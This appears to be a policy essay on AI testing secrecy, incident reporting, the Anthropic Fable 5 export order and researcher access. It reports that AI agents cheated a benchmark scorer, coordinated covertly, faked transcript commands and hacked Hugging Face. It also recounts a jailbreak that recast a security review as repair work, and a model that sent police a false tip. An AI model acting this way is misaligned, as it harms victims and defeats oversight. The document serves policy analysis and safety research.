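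Consistency matters because the government is not neutral. The Pentagon was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when Trump signed the order. If the NSA declared an Anthropic model covered but not a competitor's similar model, outsiders could not tell whether the tests or the dispute explained the difference.

### What secrecy does to a measurement

ExploitGym, a public benchmark for hacking ability, gives an AI agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Many of the tasks are impossible because the vulnerability can't be exploited in the intended way. The benchmark's developers put the share at 30–40%, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

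Suppose that 35% of the tasks are impossible. If a model solves a share *a* of the possible tasks and cheats its way to a pass on a share *c* of the impossible ones, its score is:

0.65*a* + 0.35*c*

A model that solves 80% of the possible tasks without cheating scores 52%. A weaker model that solves only 50% of them but cheats on 60% of the impossible ones scores 53.5%, so it looks slightly more dangerous even though it is worse at hacking. If officials had set the threshold at 70%, no model could have crossed it without cheating, because only 65% of the tasks are possible.

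These numbers are only illustrative, and the NSA may build better tests. But a classified benchmark can have the same fault, and far fewer people can notice it. Outsiders can't rerun the test or examine the tasks. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't argue that it's in the wrong place. And if the NSA clears a model that later proves dangerous, other testers can't learn from the mistake unless someone tells them about it.

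Secrecy also has advantages. A developer can train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then means little. Published tasks may also teach attackers something, especially in biology. Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Companies may also tell testers more if they know their failures won't be published.

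Models can now study a test themselves. Some of OpenAI's agents had read the ExploitGym paper and planned their cheating around how they thought the scoring worked. Hiding the scorer might not have helped, because these agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about it.

Each of these arguments applies to some parts of an evaluation and not to others:

| Part of the evaluation | Best reason for secrecy | What outsiders lose |
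|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Developers can train on them, and some help attackers | The chance to find broken tasks |
| Prompts and tools | Less skilled attackers can reuse them | A way to judge whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Scoring method | Models can learn to fool it | A way to spot scores that reward cheating |
| Threshold | Developers can aim just below it | The ability to plan for it or dispute it |
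| Result | It can point attackers to a useful model or make companies less candid | A warning, and evidence about whether the test works |
| Who decides, how, and with what appeal | Very little | The ability to prepare or object |

If a developer makes its model worse at hacking to stay below a threshold, the policy has worked. Keeping the threshold secret helps only if the developer could otherwise lower the model's score without lowering its ability, for example by training it to underperform in tests. Even then, it is better to check whether the model's score reflects its full ability.

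A tester can also keep tasks private without classifying them, as exam boards do. Classification adds security clearances, which shut out most academics and nearly all foreign researchers, including many who could find the mistakes. Officials could reduce this harm by publishing a few sample tasks and an error rate, and by giving some outside experts clearances to repeat the tests. The order leaves room for this by letting officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

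Secrecy may spread to tests that used to be public. Hickok cites news from June that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI's comparison of two Chinese models still came out in July, so any such request did not stop all publication.

### Confidential sharing among companies

Incidents raise a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has the most private of the current arrangements for sharing information. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities. By 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were taking part. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, including safety research.

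The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for confidentiality on the grounds that companies will share less if they fear that a regulator, a competitor or a court will use the information against them. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reports to government. Companies would report serious incidents, which would be precisely defined, to an authority, and would share near misses and odd behaviour through the voluntary channel. If telling a competitor about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it, companies would have good reason not to tell anyone.

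This worry is stronger after Executive Order 14409, which also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking with AI, including hacking by AI agents. A company that admits its agent broke into someone's computer might be giving prosecutors evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result, but it gives no figures. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how it is enforced, as a commenter on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out. The same commenter thought private channels could still help, because a company's lawyers may let its researchers tell other labs things the researchers aren't allowed to publish.

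The more serious limit is that only six companies take part. Hugging Face is not one of them, so OpenAI could have warned every other participant about its agents without reaching the victim. University researchers and smaller developers don't take part either. The Forum plans to bring in more companies and perhaps governments. Others have proposed a central database of incidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society argues that companies could find root causes more easily by looking at several similar incidents together.

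### A duty to tell the government

The White House at first left incidents mostly to the companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all three. The accord explicitly covers models that hack into systems their developers didn't intend them to enter, so it treats misalignment as part of the problem.

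The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The auditors' findings go to the board, and the accord doesn't appear to require companies to publish them.

Ten days later the tone changed. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody had processed them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the response from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. The task force said it was "not optional" for companies to "immediately disclose incidents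 involving their models", repair the harm, and cooperate with police.

The task force did not define an incident, name a law that created the reporting duty, or set a penalty. The Frontier Model Forum had warned about these faults in May. Companies that take "incidents" literally will overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and those that read the word narrowly may leave out the near misses that researchers most want to study.

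The statement helped openness in one way. Officials told Anthropic that they expected full transparency towards the public as well as the victims, and Anthropic published a report the same day. The report left out details of the government agencies involved, so the public learned about the visa applications from a State Department official. Still, a body that calls reporting "a critical national security obligation" demanded disclosure two months after the White House refused to publish its own framework.

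It is unclear whether that will last. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build the reporting system, which should warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Such a system could be valuable even if its contents stay secret, but researchers will learn from it only if somebody publishes the lessons.

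### What METR published about Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face received much more public scrutiny. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate its agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI and published their report on August 26. They had over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' private reasoning.

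The agents were supposed to work on ExploitGym tasks in isolation. METR reconstructed what happened instead:

1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, a shared store from which they could install software.
2. On July 8 one agent started a message board by creating folders there whose names were the messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it.
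3. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way.
4. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the group hoped to find clues there from other runs of the test.
5. On July 11 agents used malicious datasets to get into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 joined the attack.

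As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were worried about, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first day and passed.

A confidential report to the government or to other companies would probably have described the break-in and the repairs. METR's public report also described how the agents behaved as a group, which matters well beyond OpenAI. Over 90% of the agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack, although they realised it was unethical and outside their task. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, and "recruiters" pressured others to do the same. Testing agents one at a time would miss this behaviour.

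Readers also learned that agents had faked parts of their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small tests, but many companies monitor agents by reading such transcripts, so they now have a reason to check whether theirs can be faked. About 5% of the agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could already use, although OpenAI had turned off its cyber safeguards for the test.

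Some of this might have come out anyway, since OpenAI gave a talk about the incident in early August and published its own report. But METR could check the data independently. For example, it looked for the transcripts that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages, and the results suggested that well over 95% of the relevant messages came from agents in its dataset. Hugging Face's published account also let METR confirm when the attack had ended.

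### How independent was it?

OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and the two agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had failed, or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the public report. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important without the report noting it.

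METR acknowledges that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The argument about candour therefore applies to published reports too, since investigators who rely on voluntary access have to keep the company willing to share information.

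A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making it compulsory for severe incidents. METR itself had called for broader investigations that trace misbehaviour back to training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says these could take weeks or months.

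METR's methods had weaknesses too. The transcripts were so long that its staff left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Because METR disclosed this, readers can treat the more colourful anecdotes with caution.

### What Europe put into law

American law covers little of this. Congress has not defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one, and Axios reports that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The European Union has a published legal basis for both testing and reporting. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A company can dispute that label, and the European Commission must publish a list of models that carry it.

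The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk or, when other information is not enough, to check whether the company is following the law. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons for each request, and it can fine a company that refuses. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, the month the White House decided to keep its framework private.

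The published threshold, the amount of computing used in training, is easy to check but is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack. A good classified test of hacking ability could measure the danger much better. European law mainly lets companies and researchers know the rules in advance. It does not make everything public, because officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain.

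The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets sensible deadlines for incident reports. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, a company first reports a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity. It then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause.

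METR's experience supports this approach. After its first two days at OpenAI, it had seen only about 285 transcripts and thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project. On its third visit, it learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had been directing hundreds of other agents.

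## What happened when the United States put export controls on two AI models?

In June 2026 the United States had no published procedure like Europe's for dealing with a dangerous AI model that was already on sale. When officials decided that Claude Fable 5 was dangerous, they used export law instead. Their order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The government and Anthropic still disagree about some basic facts, including whether the company had refused to fix the problem.

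### The launch and the Amazon paper

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for general release, so it relied heavily on Fable's safeguards. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic says that its teams, the American government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Officials knew about the planned launch and did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

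The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers that pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set these to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin" and made Fable's larger than any earlier model's.

Amazon's researchers got past the classifiers within two days. Katie Moussouris, who had helped repair the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools, read their paper because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She wrote for Luta Security, the company she runs, that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs, which took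 several manual steps.

In one case the model also produced a "proof of concept", code showing that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Defenders use these to check that a patch works, and attackers can use them as a blueprint. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

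### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). That is how coordinated disclosure normally begins, and the matter might have stayed between the two companies. But on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

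White House officials asked the NSA to help review the findings. The agency said it believed someone could remove Fable's guardrails, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day, Friday, June 12, differ. Anthropic's side says the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls. He argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to be dangerous and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model.

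Someone close to Anthropic said that the first request came around noon and that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. If those times are right, the two sides had about four hours to talk, which is enough time for officials to have pleaded with him but not enough to settle a technical disagreement about a research paper.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

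Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington that Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts think no company can currently build. Lutnick first eased the controls on June 26, with a letter letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, note that it changed nothing for Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which is understandable because Anthropic knew exactly who would be using it.

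The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with officials on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. OpenAI, meanwhile, had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

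### Why a nationality rule closed an online service

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. The order was probably an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Just Security, the power to issue such letters covers activities that the Commerce Department finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. A chip maker that gets such a letter about a Chinese customer knows what it is shipping and to whom, so it can stop that shipment and continue with the rest of its business.

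A jailbreak that turns up ordinary software flaws has no obvious connection to weapons of mass destruction. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, raised other doubts in Herrera and Nolan's article. He argued that the law was not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially when people use a model over the internet and never receive a copy. The order might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts in the encryption cases treated published code as speech. Bullock thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the order ended without a court testing these arguments.

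The rule was also very hard to follow. An online service usually has a customer's internet address and payment details, but neither reveals citizenship, so it can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American colleague. A business account may cover thousands of employees, so Anthropic would have needed each customer to check its own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for such checks. Setting these up would have taken much longer than the few hours Anthropic had.

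Officials may have wanted a complete shutdown. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised two presidents, suggested this to Scientific American, and it fits the ultimatum, in which officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down for everybody. The order was far too broad for keeping technology from foreigners, since it covered close allies and Anthropic's own engineers. It makes more sense as an emergency recall by officials who had no recall power and used the closest law available.

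### The government's case

Anthropic's own warnings were the best argument for acting. For two months it had said that Mythos could do great harm in the wrong hands, and White House officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. They were baffled when he declined to withdraw a model whose safeguards had just failed. Fable has all of Mythos's capabilities, so officials worried less about the handful of flaws reported in Amazon's paper than about what the next bypass might unlock. They reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

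This also explains why officials left other companies' models alone. One official told Axios that they did not consider those models national-security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a weaker model's ability to find the same flaws hardly matters, because a complete jailbreak of that model would release much less capability.

Officials also had reasons to doubt Anthropic's control over who used Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China, though the company named in news reports has denied any such link. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. In Albergotti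 (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a person familiar with the matter says officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. China might have used the model for hacking, and might also have copied some of its abilities by training another model on its answers.

The order was also short-lived. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said at the start that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and put Fable back on sale as soon as possible, and Anthropic did both within three weeks. Anthropic now blocks the technique almost completely and has promised to monitor the channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock. It might have moved more slowly without the pressure.

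The suspicions about China are the weakest part of this case. Anthropic says the White House did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the order. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had already cut off a telecoms company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls. Officials could have dealt with other doubtful customers in the same way.

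The NSA's finding is harder to assess because its analysis is secret. "Strip away" could mean that the agency found a way to unlock most of Mythos's abilities, which would justify a very strong response. It could also mean only that Amazon's technique worked, which nobody disputed. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the NSA probably found only that Amazon's technique worked, or the two agencies disagreed.

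### The critics' case

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same proof of concept. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named publicly available models that others could test. It also argued that no company could release a model if governments recalled one for every narrow jailbreak. Anthropic supports giving government the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

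Moussouris went further and denied that Amazon had found a real bypass. She said the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders is help them find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, which they do constantly. She also predicted that Anthropic could not "meaningfully" fix the behaviour without making the model less useful for defence. The new classifier does stop the technique, so she was partly wrong, but Anthropic admits that it also blocks harmless work more often.

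Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had over 40 signatories on the evening of June 14. SC Media counted 126 soon afterwards, including at least 26 current or former chief security officers, and the total was close to 150 by June 16. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and asked officials to base restrictions on scientific evidence and keep them to the minimum necessary.

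Some people in the field found the letter unconvincing. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories were playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted one another. If Fable is no better than its rivals, losing it for a few weeks should not hurt defenders much. The signatories could reply that the tasks in Amazon's paper were easy for any good model, while Fable was still better at harder work. That is a sensible position, but they would be conceding that the underlying model is special, which is what worried the government.

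Others objected mainly to the process. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, accepted that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified. But he wanted Congress to set clear rules for testing and approving models, and he thought the administration's motives were hard to trust because it had been openly hostile to Anthropic. Sacks denied that Anthropic's earlier fight with the Pentagon had anything to do with the order.

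A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the crux was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", and that "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. This should worry researchers in particular, because companies routinely have to decide whether a reported flaw is minor. If arguing that a finding is minor can lead to a ban, a company will be tempted to treat every finding as serious, whatever its engineers think.

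### How serious was the jailbreak?

Neither side had an agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. After Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with partners in its Glasswing programme, that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It combines scores for four things:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
2. **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
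3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, it gets level 0 without further scoring. Amazon's finding would probably get a 0, because much weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated score, for example when it has no quick way to stop the technique, but it cannot lower the level.

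The scale would have helped in June by getting the two sides to argue about the same question. But it measures what a jailbreak has already released, while the government was worried about what else the same weakness might release. Breadth covers part of this worry, but scorers don't consider it when the capability gain is zero.

Another difficulty is that jailbreaks are compared with existing tools, so their scores can fall while the total danger rises. Anthropic's own example is Log4Shell, the flaw in Log4j that an Alibaba engineer reported in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. That is reasonable for a single old flaw, but as open-weight models improve, more and more hacking help will count as nothing new. The idea of marginal risk has the same weakness when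 companies use it to justify releasing model weights.

### What defenders and foreign staff lost

The order cut off everyone's access to Fable for eighteen days, starting three days after its launch. The approved American organisations lost Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and other Glasswing partners waited longer. Parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this happened after the new restrictions, so the order may have contributed, along with the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

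The damage to security is mostly inferred. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found 271 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview and fixed them in a single release, after earlier finding 22 with Opus 4.6. The two searches may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests a better model can find many flaws that a weaker one misses. A team that loses such a model for two weeks will probably take longer to fix some flaws. But Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so Glasswing members may have kept Mythos Preview and lost only the upgrade. The critics identified no attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access.

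The shutdown briefly removed the most capable model that outsiders could study for misalignment research. Few projects can have depended on the model, since it had launched only three days earlier. A researcher planning a year-long study has more reason to worry, because Lutnick has the right to reimpose the controls and the model might disappear halfway through.

The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from a model that some of them may have helped to build. Axios reported that the effects were immediate because many foreign-born staff need the company's models for their work, though the rule would not have applied to those who had become American citizens. Fixing a jailbreak requires people to attack the model repeatedly and check the results, so barring foreign safeguards engineers from that work would have slowed the repair that the government was demanding. There is no public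 account of how much this happened. If the order had lasted for months, AI companies would have had to divide their safety teams by citizenship, as some defence contractors do.

### Stricter safeguards

Fable refused many harmless requests before the government got involved, so the order can't be the only cause of its refusals. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes safety filters that were already aggressive, and the open letter says the filters were a joke among security professionals on launch day.

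Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it trained in response flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how much more often. When a request is flagged, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user still gets help, though it is weaker. An unnoticed switch would ruin an experiment comparing models, which is a good reason for Anthropic to tell users each time it happens, as it has promised to do.

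Under Anthropic's published rules, Fable should help people write secure code, debug, fix known flaws, and analyze malware. It should refuse to help with developing exploits or with penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems, although security professionals routinely do both. Anthropic says it will block such work until it has better ways to confirm that a user is legitimate. That decision follows from the model's abilities, so Anthropic would probably have made it without the order.

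In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris thinks every American developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails so that the government doesn't single it out. The incentive is real, because a ban hurts a company far more than refusing a harmless request does. But customers can switch to a less restrictive competitor, and Anthropic has since rewritten the rules for Fable's biology classifier, over several weeks and with advice from outside experts, to allow more harmless work. It may do the same in cybersecurity, although an official is more likely to notice a new jailbreak than widespread frustration among programmers.

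### Would you report the next one?

Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak to the model's developer, as security experts usually recommend. Within days the model was no longer available, and some Amazon employees were joking that their company had "snitched". This may make people who find other jailbreaks less willing to report them.

Suppose a company's security team uses a model every day and finds a way around its safeguards. As an illustration, say that getting the flaw fixed is worth as much to the team as one day's use of the model, and that a ban would last eighteen days, as it did in June. Reporting makes the team worse off if it thinks the chance of a ban is more than:

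1 ÷ 18 ≈ 5.6%

A team that cares about public safety would accept a higher risk. But the people who depend most on a model often know it best, and they have the most to lose by reporting a flaw.

A competitor has the opposite incentive. It loses nothing if its rival's model disappears and might gain customers, so it has reason to report even a trivial flaw, and to tell the government rather than the developer. Amazon had mixed incentives, because it sells its own AI services but had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a ban. At least five other companies, which Axios did not name, also contacted officials.

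Outside reviewers also risk personal attacks. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, administration sources called Moussouris a "radical Democrat" after she disagreed with the government's reading of the paper, even though she sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. A less established researcher might decide that reviewing the next paper isn't worth the risk.

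Developers may respond by removing useful abilities so that there is less for anyone to unlock. Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". But Anthropic's rules still allow Fable to find flaws that other widely available models can find. Companies could also invite fewer outsiders to test their models, or ask testers not to write down their findings, and either change would be hard to detect from outside.

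The early evidence on reporting is mixed. Anthropic opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, which runs such schemes, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its fairly open terms to pressure from the June order. The programme made it easier, at least in principle, to report a jailbreak to Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of reports received, and a rise would be hard to interpret because any new programme attracts reports. A better test would be whether people who depend on a model report as many flaws as they used to, and whether more reports now go to the government first.

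Anthropic has promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one privately to the company may, in effect, also be reporting it to the people who can ban the model. China's 48-hour rule for software flaws works similarly but is compulsory. Officials have good reason to want early warning, but they could reduce the harm to safety research by committing in advance to give developers a fixed time to repair any jailbreak below a certain severity, and by saying publicly what evidence would justify a recall. A researcher could then report a minor flaw without worrying that the report would lead to a sudden ban.

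## Which outside researchers get access, and on what terms?

The June export order shut everyone out of Fable 5 for eighteen days. Other limits on the strongest models last longer and depend on what an outsider wants to do. Independent evaluators check whether a company's models and safeguards are as safe as the company thinks. Security researchers use models to find flaws in other software. Academics who study misalignment want to know why models deceive people or cheat, and often don't mind whose model they study. By late 2026, companies had special arrangements for some evaluators and security researchers, while academics mostly used open-weight models or the service any customer can buy.

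### How much access does the work need?

Security researchers mainly need a model that will help with the exploits and penetration tests Fable 5 refuses. They rarely need the model's weights.

Evaluators need more access than they used to get, which was a nearly finished model shortly before its release. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their developers, thinks testing only the final version is not enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the trouble behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company before anyone outside has used it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures,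 which an evaluator can't judge by questioning the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

Some companies had accepted part of this argument before the June order. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning those models write before answering.

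Misalignment research at universities varies more in the access it needs. Researchers can study whether a chatbot flatters people through ordinary use, but interpretability work needs the model's weights. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that even repeating someone else's test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

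Safeguards can also distort an experiment. As an illustration, suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of a researcher's prompts, and a classifier sends a tenth of the prompts to a weaker model. The classifier picks the suspicious-looking prompts, so the original model might have misbehaved on, say, 20% of those. The researcher sees its behaviour only on the rest, where the rate is:

(0.05 − 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.3%

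The model looks a third safer than it is, and running more prompts of the same kind won't correct the error.

| Group | Access the work usually needs | What it gets in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Unreleased models, private reasoning, training records, conversations with staff | Much of this, for a few organisations under contract |
| Security researchers | A strong model with fewer safeguards | Vetted programmes, with a government say over the strongest models |
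| Academics studying misalignment | Anything from ordinary use to the weights | Ordinary use with safeguards on, and the weights of open models only |

### How do the tiers work?

In a tiered scheme, the public gets the strictest version of a model, people who pass a check get one that refuses less, and a small group may get a model that the company doesn't sell to anyone else.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is at the top of this range. It admits organisations that defend important software or infrastructure and gives them Mythos models without the safeguards that limit Fable. Anthropic originally chose the members itself.

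OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is easier to join. When OpenAI launched it in February 2026, individuals could qualify by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for whole teams. Researchers who needed a more permissive model had to apply for an invitation. By June, OpenAI was offering trusted access to GPT-5.5 and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Independent researchers can get access more easily through an identity check than under a rule that admits only selected organisations, though the check proves much less. It can identify someone and make them easier to trace after an attack, but it can't show that they plan to use an exploit for defence.

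Neither scheme helps misalignment research much, because both unlock help with hacking, while someone studying deception would usually rather see the model's private reasoning. A university group also seems a poor candidate for a programme that selects defenders, because it has no power grid or browser to protect.

### The government joins the selection

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to roughly 20 unnamed customers that the Trump administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access at the government's request but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI also said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. Representative Lori Trahan complained that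 officials were choosing company by company, without any law, process or oversight.

The temporary limits on Sol don't seem to have kept out the evaluators OpenAI was already working with, but other researchers who wanted to study the model had to wait. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of Sol dated July 9. The assessment covered deception, scheming and sabotage, and included pre-release versions of the model.

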